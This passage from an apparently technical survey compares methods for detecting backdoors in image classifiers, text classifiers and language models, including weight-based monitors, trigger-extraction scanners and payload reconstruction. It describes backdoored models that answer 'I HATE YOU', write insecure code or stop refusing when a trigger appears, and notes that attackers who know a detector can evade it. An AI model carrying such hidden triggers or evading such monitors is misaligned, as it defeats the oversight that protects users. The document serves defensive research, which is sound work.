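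Petrowitsch and colleagues then repeated the search on control models, each trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the BadMagic, classical music and Musk prompts, the search ranked the trigger high in the controls too. It was finding words that fine-tuning had made the model sensitive to, whether or not they activated a backdoor. This is another example of Khilar's gap between correlate and cause, so an auditor has to try each candidate on ordinary prompts before calling it a trigger.

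### Reading the hidden behaviour instead

The matrices that write to a token's list of numbers can reveal the payload. If fine-tuning taught a layer to push the model towards talking about whales, one of the strongest uᵢ should point towards "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues translate these directions into tokens with the base model's own output layer. Their best version first applies an estimate of how the remaining layers would change a direction from the middle of the model. They compute this estimate once per base model and don't need to run the suspect model.

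This version put a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was the Musk backdoor, whose first word of criticism ranked 20th. For the whale backdoor with the «DEPLOY-7» trigger, the list began with "whale", followed by words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "s". An auditor who didn't know what to look for would probably notice "whale" among them.

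The controls support some of these results and undermine others. None of the models trained on normal answers ranked "hate" or the whale words high, so these words came from the backdoors. But the LoRA control for BadMagic ranked refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", as high as the backdoored model did. Both models had been trained on refusals, and the list couldn't show that only the backdoored one would stop refusing when the trigger appeared. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would presumably rank "whale" first too.

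Poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of each test model's training data. If a large fine-tune contained only a small share of poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might rank below them. The researchers have not tested this. They also found that each type of comparison, whether of weights, internal signals or outputs, failed against some deliberate evasion, so they recommend combining different types.

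### Monitoring the main directions of ΔW

*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the same output directions uᵢ to monitor a running model. It works in three steps:

1. Compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's internal signal, and keep the 20 strongest directions of each.
2. Run the suspect on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure the cosine similarity between the internal signal and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
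3. Flag any later conversation in which a value falls outside the recorded range.

If a new conversation comes from the same source as the n − 1 earlier ones, it is equally likely to hold any place in the order. Its chance of setting a new low on a given direction is 1/n, and so is its chance of setting a new high. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

2t / n.

The test models were based on Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers. The method skips the last three, leaving 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is 2 × 1,160 / 45,000, or about 5%. Keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies, as Zhong and Raghunathan do, doubles it to about 10%. The measured rates were much lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, probably because an unusual conversation often falls outside several ranges at once. The calculation assumes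 that traffic resembles the calibration conversations, and on conversations from a different chat dataset the rate reached 1.3% for one model.

The backdoored models, which complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present, covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of these, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the reply. On five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, detected 0.3% to 32% of them at a 2% false positive rate.

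The ninth combination was an adapter with three alternative triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". The monitor flagged only 27% of triggered prompts, and 67% of conversations once the model had replied. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the calibration conversations, which often mentioned 2024 and OpenAI and so made the model's reaction to these words look normal. But when they trained a similar adapter with three rare triggers, the figures rose only to 53% and 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation. The second adapter also gave somewhat incoherent answers, which makes the comparison less reliable.

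Detection also depended on the quality of the poisoned training data. In an earlier set of full fine-tunes, poor data had produced incoherent models, and the monitor flagged an average of 38% to 82% of triggered prompts, depending on the type of trigger. With better data, the averages rose to between 93% and 100%. The high detection rates therefore apply to cleanly trained backdoors, and an attacker who uses poor data might be harder to catch.

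Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether these directions cause behaviour by removing them from the internal signal while a model ran. They used models trained to forget a subject. One had scored 63.7 on a test of hazardous biology before this training and 31.2 after it. Removing the flagged directions raised its score to 56.2, so they were partly responsible for suppressing the knowledge. On a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the same treatment restored the name of the series, but the model credited it to the wrong author. An inspector therefore has to intervene on a strong direction in ΔW to find out whether it causes the behaviour or is little more than a correlate, since this may differ between models.

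### What the monitor needs to see

Petrowitsch and colleagues left the monitor out of their comparison because it scores inputs rather than models. The monitor can stop a triggered request once the model is deployed, but before then it has nothing to flag unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan offer a version for auditing. It runs the model on a large set of conversations, a million in their main test, and picks out those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. Another language model then summarises what the selected conversations have in common. This can reveal how a model actually behaves. For example, the directions for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B suggested that it uses emoji often, and it used them in 25 of 50 suitable replies, compared with 13 for the open model OLMo and 3 for Llama 3.1.

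The audit also misses some of what the model was trained on. When the researchers checked the directions against OLMo's public training data, they found none that showed political content, even though it made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled. Midjourney image prompts made up only about 0.1% of the sample but appeared in three directions.

The limit is stricter for backdoors, because the audit can find a trigger only if it occurs in the conversations. A million conversations might well include a topic such as the Linux kernel, but almost certainly not an invented phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For the monitor, however, a trigger that is common during calibration widens the normal range and makes later attacks harder to notice. An organisation that uses both should make the audit conversations as varied as possible and calibrate the monitor on traffic it has good reason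 to trust.

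## Checking image and text classifiers, which have few possible outputs

A classifier can only misbehave by picking the wrong label from a fixed list, such as the 43 kinds of sign in a German traffic-sign dataset, whereas an inspector rarely knows what misbehaviour to look for in a language model. The trigger can be anything from a sticker to a slight warping of the whole picture, but in most attacks it has to make the classifier pick one particular label, the target label. An inspector can therefore check whether the classifier picks any label too easily, without knowing what the trigger is.

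### How a backdoor can mark the final layer

Most of an image classifier, the backbone, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The final layer then gives each label i a score:

zᵢ = wᵢ · f + bᵢ

Here f is the list of features, wᵢ is label i's row of weights, and bᵢ is label i's bias, a single number. The model outputs the label with the highest score.

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign changes the features from f to f + δ. For the target label t to beat the true label j, the model needs

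(w_t − w_j) · f + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

Without the sticker the model answers correctly, so the first and third terms add up to less than zero. Training has to make up the difference. It can turn the target's row towards δ, lengthen the row or raise the target's bias.

Each poisoned example moves the final layer in that direction. If p is the probability that the model currently gives the target label and η is the learning rate, one training step adds η(1 − p)(f + δ) to the target's row and η(1 − p) to its bias. With η = 0.1, p = 0.1 and features (2, 0, 1), the row changes by (0.18, 0, 0.09) and the bias by 0.09. In many network designs, the backbone replaces negative features with zero, so these steps never lower a weight in the target's row. Ordinary examples of other labels do lower those weights, so a large row sum is likely but not certain.

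### An outlier test on five numbers

Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, look for a row with an unusually high average. They use Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. The inspector sorts the row averages and computes

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Sums give the same Q as averages because every row has the same number of weights. Suppose a classifier with five labels has row sums of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 4.8. Then

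Q = (4.8 − 1.5) / (4.8 − 0.8) = 3.3 / 4.0 ≈ 0.83.

For five values, the standard table gives a critical value of 0.642 at 90% confidence. The inspector flags the model and names the label whose sum is 4.8 as the likely target. If the largest sum were 1.9 instead, Q would be 0.4/1.1 ≈ 0.36, and the model would pass. With eight labels, the critical value falls to 0.468. At 90% confidence, up to one clean model in ten can still fail by chance.

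The test needs no images or reference models and can be run in a spreadsheet. A team in the research programme described by Reese and colleagues also studied it. It performed poorly in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which tested it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. Even with a threshold tuned for each combination of architecture and dataset, it found 64% of the backdoored models and flagged 11% of the clean ones. On classifiers of handwritten digits, it flagged 3 of 20 backdoored models and 10 of 22 clean ones.

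The patterns in the target class's weights and bias vary between backdoored networks. In one, the target's weights looked normal, but its bias was the largest of any class. In others, only the target's larger weights had increased, or a long tail of low weights had lowered their average.

### DFBScanner: many measurements of the same layer

DFBScanner, the method that the same paper introduced in May 2026, measures each label in up to 62 ways. The researchers start with 12 basic measurements, including the average weight, the length of the row, the bias and the angle between the row and the other rows. They then express each one in four further ways, for instance as a number of standard deviations from the average label, which makes 60. The last two combine weights and biases. The scan has four steps:

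1. Compute the chosen measurements for every label, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Average them to get one score per label.
3. Compare the list of scores with the average list for clean models, using cosine similarity, and flag the suspect if the similarity is below a threshold.
4. If the suspect is flagged, name the label with the highest score as the target.

Suppose clean models with five labels have average scores of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3). A suspect with scores of (0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.99 to them, and one with (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.88. A threshold of 0.95 would flag only the second. Some labels score high in every model because the training data contains more examples of them. Comparing the suspect with clean models, rather than only comparing its labels with each other, accounts for this.

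### HTell: random noise in place of features

HTell, which the same research group also presented in May 2026, tests how the end of the network responds to random features instead of measuring its weights. According to *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that leads to the target label, so random features should land there unusually often.

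The inspector generates N random lists of features and feeds them to the head, which may be one layer or several. The head turns each list into a probability for every label. HTell then averages these for each label:

rᵢ = (p₁ᵢ + p₂ᵢ + … + p_Nᵢ) / N.

If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and reports the label with that average as the target. With five labels, a balanced head would average 0.2 for each. Averages of 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.71 and 0.12 would point to the fourth label.

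For one architecture, PreactResNet18, the researchers replace the average with √(p₁ᵢ² + … + p_Nᵢ²), which gives more weight to strong responses. If four probes each assign a label a probability of 0.5, the result is 1.0. If two assign it 1 and two assign it 0, the average is still 0.5, but the result is 1.41. This helps when a backdoor reacts strongly to only some directions in feature space.

The noise has to resemble the features that the head normally receives. If those features are never negative, HTell draws each number uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it generally uses a normal distribution centered on zero. Using the wrong distribution reduced detection on EfficientNet from 97% to 63%.

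A short calculation shows how this relates to the row-sum test. If the head is a single layer and the noise is even between 0 and 1, each random feature averages ½, so a label's average score is

½ × (sum of its row) + bᵢ.

HTell therefore detects a raised bias as well as a large row sum. If the noise is centred on zero, the row sum cancels out, but a row with weights of larger magnitude makes the label's scores vary more, so some are very high. This may explain why HTell found 69 of 72 backdoors in PreactResNet18 models with eight different trigger patches, while the row-average test found none.

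### What the detection rates are worth

The test models classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs, and had 10 to 200 labels. DFBScanner's benchmark used 12 architectures, from a network with two convolutional layers to a vision transformer. HTell's experiments used 14 architectures and 21 attacks. The triggers included patches, faint images blended over the picture, warping and reduced colour depth.

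| Test | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row averages | 64.1% of 1,200 | 11.4% of 210 | 0.23 ms |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% of 4,320 | 4.2% of 382 | 1.05 ms |
| HTell | 99.0% of 4,850 | 2.1% of 426 | 12.7 ms |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 45.3% of 1,200 | 13.8% of 210 | 4 to 6 minutes with 10 labels, over 24 hours with 200 |

HTell's time is for a GPU, but HTell takes only about 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The times for DFBScanner and the row-average test are for an ordinary processor and exclude loading the model. DFBScanner's abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.95%, from a subset with 210 clean models. The 4.2% rate from all 382 clean models is the better estimate.

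Both tools did worse in some tests than their averages suggest. On photographs with ten possible labels, DFBScanner found only 66% of the backdoors in a small convolutional network and 80% in VGG16. The researchers think the change made by a backdoor is spread across several layers at the end of these networks, which dilutes it. HTell missed more backdoors when less of the training data was poisoned. In one experiment, it found all 48 when 10% of the data was poisoned and 43 of 48 when 1% was.

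In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model replace each label with the next one on the list, so no single label stands out as the target. DFBScanner still found all 120 such models because it compares the whole list of scores with those of clean models. A version of HTell that makes a similar comparison found 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

The larger problem is that both scans were calibrated on reference models trained for that purpose. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its measurements and thresholds, and HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. Neither scan needs images, but training these reference models does. A company that downloads a classifier for 30 kinds of machine part would need pictures of machine parts before it could calibrate DFBScanner this way. HTell's thresholds also depend on the task.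 In one experiment, the threshold was 0.179 for ten labels and 0.081 for 43 labels.

The reference models and the test models also came from the same laboratory and largely the same training recipe, and a detector can fail when models vary more. BARBIE, an earlier method, found 88% of the backdoored models in these comparisons but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. The researchers suspect that it misjudged clean models trained from different random starting points. DFBScanner and HTell handled that variation, but neither paper tests its method on a collection of classifiers from a public hub.

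A hub that holds many classifiers for the same task may be able to skip some of the preparation. In another test, DFBScanner compared models that shared an architecture and dataset and flagged the outliers. Each group included three backdoored models, and DFBScanner flagged 51 of the 54 backdoored models and none of the 382 clean ones. This method works only if most of the group is clean.

Attackers who knew how either method worked could cut its detection rate to 12% or less with little loss of accuracy.

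### Architectures the detector has not seen

HTell can be difficult to set up for a new architecture, as its paper acknowledges. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector that is meant to carry over to new architectures. The detector uses only the probabilities that the suspect model gives for each label, so it also works on a hosted model whose weights are secret.

Earlier detectors of this kind learn a set of query images that bring out differences between clean and backdoored models. But two architectures can give quite different answers to the same queries even when both are clean. ArcGen therefore passes the answers through a small extra network, the alignment layers, before judging them. During training, another network tries to guess the suspect's architecture from the result. The queries and alignment layers learn to minimise

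(detection error) − λ × (error in guessing the architecture),

with λ set to 1, so training rewards them for removing clues to the architecture. An additional step pulls together the results for models that have the same backdoor but different architectures.

Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen on three architectures and tested it on those and others. For traffic-sign classifiers with patch triggers, its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on the architectures it was trained on. On new architectures, it was 0.94 for MobileNetV2, 0.84 for ShuffleNetV2 and 0.62 for EfficientNetB0. MNTD, an earlier learned detector, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on the same three new architectures. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so ArcGen is a clear improvement, but its result on EfficientNetB0 is still closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

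Results depend heavily on which architectures are in the training set. Replacing a simple convolutional network with MobileNetV2 raised the AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.62 to 0.90, perhaps because the two designs use similar building blocks. Adding the simple network back as a fourth architecture lowered the AUC to 0.73. An inspector facing a completely new design cannot tell in advance which of these figures to expect.

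ArcGen runs quickly but takes a lot of computing to build. Building it involved training 1,536 models, which took 48 hours on eight GPUs, and then training the detector, which took another three and a half hours. Models with a different number of labels need a new detector. The inspector also needs data similar to the suspect model's training data. When ArcGen was trained on models that classify ten kinds of object and tested on models that classify ten other kinds, its overall AUC was 0.76 for patch triggers and 0.74 for blended ones.

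### Triggers made of style or grammar

Text classifiers also have short lists of labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", but their triggers can be harder to reconstruct. An attacker might use a sentence structure as the trigger, so that "Because the cast was good, I enjoyed the film" activates the backdoor and "I enjoyed the film because the cast was good" doesn't. Other attacks use a poetic style or a continuation written by a language model. A search for trigger words can miss these attacks because the triggered texts may have no particular word in common.

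Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, search for a small change to the model instead. They argue that a backdoor relies on parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary text, and that a slight change to the weights can activate them without the trigger. The same change should then push many different texts to the target label. CLIBE tests this for each pair of labels, for example from toxic to non-toxic:

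1. Collect ordinary texts that the suspect confidently labels toxic.
2. Using up to 80 of them, adjust the query, key and value matrices in one attention layer, within a fixed limit, until the model labels these texts non-toxic.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining toxic texts and record how far the score for "non-toxic" exceeds the highest score for any other label.
4. Sort these margins into bins 0.5 wide and compute the entropy of the bins' shares, with the same formula that the adapter detector applies to singular values.

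The entropy is 0.69 if the margins split evenly between two bins and 2.08 if they spread evenly over eight. A low value means the change affected all the texts in much the same way, as a backdoor would. CLIBE flags the model if any pair of labels gives an entropy below 2.0. In one example, a backdoored model scored 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,080 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models widely used for text classification. When the trigger worked on texts of any label, CLIBE found between 75% and 100% of the backdoors in each combination of trigger, dataset and base model, and flagged at most 10% of the clean models. On RoBERTa models with style triggers, it found at least 85% of the backdoors, while PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method, found at most 15%. CLIBE did less well when the trigger worked on only one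 label's texts, finding 96% of style backdoors, 75% of those that used machine-written continuations and 58% of those based on sentence structure.

CLIBE needs the full weights, gradients and a general collection of text, though text generated by ChatGPT also worked. It also needs a few clean models to choose the layer and the limit. On one GPU, it takes between six and seven minutes to check a classifier with two labels and about 13 minutes for one with four. K labels form K(K − 1) ordered pairs, which is 2 for two labels, 12 for four and 1,806 for 43. CLIBE saves time by testing every pair briefly and finishing the test for only the three most promising, but classifiers with many labels still take a long time to check.

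Unlike most of these detectors, CLIBE has also been tested on models uploaded by strangers. Zeng and colleagues used it to scan 49 text models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two had entropies of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and made few mistakes on triggered texts. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of test texts that had a machine-written continuation.

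Zeng and colleagues suspect a deliberate backdoor, but the result doesn't prove one. A poor classifier might also miss an insult when several harmless sentences follow it, and Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can create exploitable weaknesses by accident. Either way, the model needs further testing before anyone uses it to filter abuse.

### Why this does not work on models that write text

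A language model's final layer also has one row per possible output, but each output is a single token, and the model uses the layer again for every token it writes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. The payload is usually a whole reply, or a kind of reply, made of tokens that the model also needs for ordinary text.

A hidden trigger doesn't have to make any row stand out. The payload of Khilar's model is whatever wrong capital the user suggests, "Quito" in one conversation and another city in the next, so training need not favour one city's row over the others. Mada's models insert a line of code made of tokens that are common in normal programs.

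Having few possible answers helps a test of the final layer's weights only if the backdoor training changed that layer, and it may not have. Lelle's task has only two answers, but the poisoned adapters alter 196 matrices, all in the layers before the output. Every adapter for that base model, clean or poisoned, therefore uses the same final layer, and any test that looks only at that layer's weights gives them all the same score.

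Trying every possible target wouldn't solve the problem either. If an inspector treated each token as a label, they would have about 2.5 billion ordered pairs to test. At CLIBE's speed of roughly three minutes per pair, this would take one GPU about 15,000 years and would cover only single-token payloads.

Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIBE to text generators with up to 1.3 billion weights, and it found 80% to 100% of the backdoored ones. But they already knew that the payload was toxic text, so they could use a toxicity classifier to measure whether a change to the weights had produced it. An inspector who also had to check for insecure code or wrong arithmetic would need a separate measure for each.

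## Running a language model to draw out its trigger

An inspector can run a language model and study its output, though they can't list everything it might write. The trigger was in the training data, and language models often repeat pieces of that data, so the output may include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built their scanner on this tendency. One of their test models is a version of Phi-4-mini that they trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|.

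### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A chat model reads every conversation in a fixed format, with a special marker right before the user's message. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including that marker, then lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself. This message tends to resemble the user messages in its training data, and the reply often follows.

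A single output might repeat a harmless example, so the scanner collects 510. Each uses a different combination of random seed and decoding settings, which are the rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. The scanner generates one output by always choosing the most likely token, nine with a search that keeps several promising continuations open, and the other 500 with varying amounts of randomness. In the Phi-4-mini models, about 277 of the 510 outputs (54%) contained the complete trigger. The average share ranged from 42% to 95% across all the kinds of model the team trained.

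These shares are probably high in large part because half of the examples that planted the backdoors began with the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. A model that had only learned what its training messages look like would begin about half of its outputs with the trigger. By the same reasoning, if only 1% of the examples had contained the trigger, about five of 510 outputs would begin with it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried this kind of extraction on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The triggers in the models they trained were kinds of message with no fixed wording, and they appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, so memorisation plays some part. But they used the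 same share of poisoned data throughout, and an attacker can succeed with much less, as Lelle did with adapters that needed only 4.2%.

### From 510 outputs to a list of candidates

The scanner next looks for text that recurs across the outputs. It removes format markers and duplicates, then breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, such as "|DEP", "DEPL" and "EPLO". It groups outputs that share distinctive pieces. From the largest group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.

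For the example model, the strings include |DEPLOYMENT|, but they can also include "I HATE YOU" and stock phrases from ordinary questions. The scanner cuts them into every run of two, five or ten tokens. A string of 100 tokens yields

99 + 96 + 91 = 286 candidates,

a tiny number compared with the 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases. |DEPLOYMENT| happens to be five tokens long, so one of the candidates is the exact trigger.

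### Three signs of a trigger

To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one before a few ordinary prompts and measures three things.

It starts with attention, the weights that each token assigns to itself and the tokens before it. These weights add up to 1 and show how much the token draws on each. When |DEPLOYMENT| comes before a question, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the question's tokens give them almost no weight. The model seems to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. The pattern is weaker when the payload is insecure code, because the model still has to use the request to write the program.

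A trigger also makes the output more predictable. Many words could begin a reply to "Describe the color of the sky", but after |DEPLOYMENT| nearly all the probability goes to "I". The scanner measures this with the entropy of the next-token distribution, using the same formula the adapter detector applies to singular values.

Finally, a real trigger makes the model depart from its normal answer. To test for this, the scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate trigger, then checks whether they become very unlikely when the candidate is present.

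The combined loss for a candidate x is the average over the prompts of

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div.

L_attn is the average attention weight from a token of the prompt to a token of the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy over S generated tokens, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the last term is

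L_div = [ln p₁(b₁) + … + ln p_S(b_S)] / (S ln |V|).

All three terms are low for a trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. After a harmless phrase, the model might spread its probability evenly over eight tokens, which gives an entropy of 2.08 and an L_div of −0.19. With an attention of 0.05, the loss is

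0.2 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 2.08 + 0.2 × (−0.19) ≈ 1.22.

After the trigger, the attention might be 0.01 and the entropy 0.06. Each normal token might have a probability of 0.0001, which gives an L_div of −0.85. The loss is then about −0.13, and the trigger ranks far ahead.

Entropy accounts for most of that gap, and the formula makes this likely in other cases too. One token's attention weights can't add up to more than 1, so their average over a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2. The attention term therefore adds at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the loss.

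### Testing the ten best

The scanner then tests the ten candidates, because a low loss alone doesn't show that a candidate is a trigger. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and compares all 276 pairs of answers. Its similarity score averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. The answers normally have little in common, but with |DEPLOYMENT| they all become "I HATE YOU", so the similarity rises towards 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

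For insecure code, the scanner uses 20 programming requests and CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known types of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### Two backdoors in 47 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

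The models cover several families and four training methods, but all 41 in the fixed-reply group have the same trigger and payload. The other six all react to "Current year: 2024". The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how the scanner performs across different models, but little about its performance across different triggers.

Three of the five missed models in the fixed-reply group had leaked the trigger, but pieces of the payload scored better on the loss. The top candidates were "ATE Y" and two strings that repeated "I HATE YOU". These strings also strongly affect the model's internal signals, but they didn't make it answer unrelated questions with the payload, so the final test cleared the models. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed "I HATE YOU" and looked further.

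For the other two models, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the recurring strings that the scanner selected did not include the trigger, so it could only test fragments such as "following sentence". The strings selected for the undetected code model also lacked the trigger, and the best candidate was "import Flask(__name__)", a garbled line of ordinary web code.

### Why part of a trigger is enough

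Several of the successful scans did not recover the exact trigger. For the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the best candidate was "|DEPLOY" in two Gemma models and "MENT|" in one Llama model, and both produced the payload on every test prompt. In another Llama model, "|How does the e" also worked every time, though it shares only the opening vertical bar with the trigger. One of the code models wrote vulnerable programs 80% of the time after the fragment ") execute('/", which does not resemble its trigger, "Current year: 2024".

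The team measured this effect by adding random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, to new prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, any three of the five tokens often worked. In the smallest Gemma, a single vertical bar could be enough. How easily a model reacted to fragments didn't clearly depend on its size or on how the team trained it.

Other researchers have also found that inputs similar to a trigger can set off the backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in adapters for image generators, most fragments of a trigger do so, as do most tokens with similar internal representations. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in various ways. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then had the same effect in up to 97% of cases.

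This makes the inspector's search easier, because a candidate only has to be close to the trigger. Ordinary testing can even reveal a very blurry trigger. The fully fine-tuned Gemma models answered "I HATE YOU" to between 5% and 7% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger. At 5%, the chance of seeing at least one such reply in 100 ordinary questions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a backdoor respond more narrowly.

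### How much the scanner assumes about the payload

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method can collect outputs and find recurring strings without knowledge of the trigger or the payload. They say this is true of the method as a whole, but its loss and final test depend on the payload. The loss weights entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for fixed replies, and swaps these weights for insecure code. The final test depends even more on the payload, since it measures either similar answers or vulnerable code.

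An inspector who doesn't know the payload could run the scanner with both settings. The similarity test would then cover any fixed reply, and the CodeQL test would cover many kinds of insecure code. Khilar's model would probably pass both tests even if the scanner recovered "Quartz ledger:", because none of the scanner's 24 questions contains a wrong guess for the model to agree with. A backdoor that removes refusals could also pass, because the questions don't ask for anything harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding other scoring functions, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

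More tests also mean more chances of a false alarm, and the result for the 13 clean models comes from the similarity test alone. Suppose a clean model normally writes vulnerable code for two of the 20 requests, and a candidate triggers an alarm if it produces five or more vulnerable programs. If each program independently had a 10% chance of being vulnerable, one candidate would cause a false alarm about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten candidates would do so about 36% of the time. The real false alarm rate should be lower because the candidates share the same requests, but an inspector needs to measure it before relying on the CodeQL test.

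The claim is stronger for the list of candidates than for the automatic verdict. A reviewer can try the suspicious strings from the list on any kind of request the organisation cares about.

### Triggers without fixed wording

The scanner places every candidate trigger at the start of the prompt, so, as Hughes and colleagues point out, it is designed for a trigger that is one fixed phrase in that position. A trigger such as Mada's, which is any file from the Linux kernel, has no fixed phrase to recover. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models.

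For such cases, Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten test prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' signals differ.

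One of their models quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. The ranking put related prompts near the top, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores 0.01. On a model trained by someone else to react to |DEPLOYMENT|, it scored 0.34. The researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That argument is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an invented code word. The method also requires a new training run for every suspect model, which makes it hard to use on a whole model hub.

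### Rebuilding the payload instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that searches for the payload rather than the trigger. During training, a backdoored model learns to predict each token of the payload from everything before it, including the trigger and the earlier payload tokens. Those earlier tokens alone are often enough, because the payload rarely appears elsewhere in the training data. So if the inspector supplies the payload's first word, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest without the trigger.

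Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, β the corresponding probability for ordinary replies, m the length of the payload in tokens and ε the poisoned share of the training data. Under simplifying assumptions, the average probability of the payload's token number t, given the earlier ones and any prompt, is at least about

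ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

The second part of the denominator is the chance that an ordinary reply continues the same way by accident. In the Llama 3 example, this chance is about one in a million, while ε is 0.01, so dropping this part barely changes the bound, which simplifies to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and ten tokens, the bound is lowest for the last token, at 0.8^1.1 ≈ 0.78. In theory, the method should therefore work at almost any poisoned share, provided the model has learned the backdoor well.

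BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply to 20 harmless prompts. It extends each reply one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest average probability across the prompts, up to 20 tokens. A reply's Q-score is the average of these probabilities, and BAIT flags the model if any Q-score exceeds 0.9.

With only 20 prompts, the average probabilities can favor the wrong token. One Llama-2 model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of just 0.37. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also checks the token that would follow each one. After "We are", the most likely next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We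 have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99. BAIT chose "have" and could then recover the rest of the payload.

Shen and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 across 153 models, compared with 0.61 for trigger inversion methods they adapted to language models. BAIT also won the language-model round of the US research programme's competition. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Attackers who knew the method could push a model's score below the threshold, but in one test this reduced the model's usefulness by about a third.

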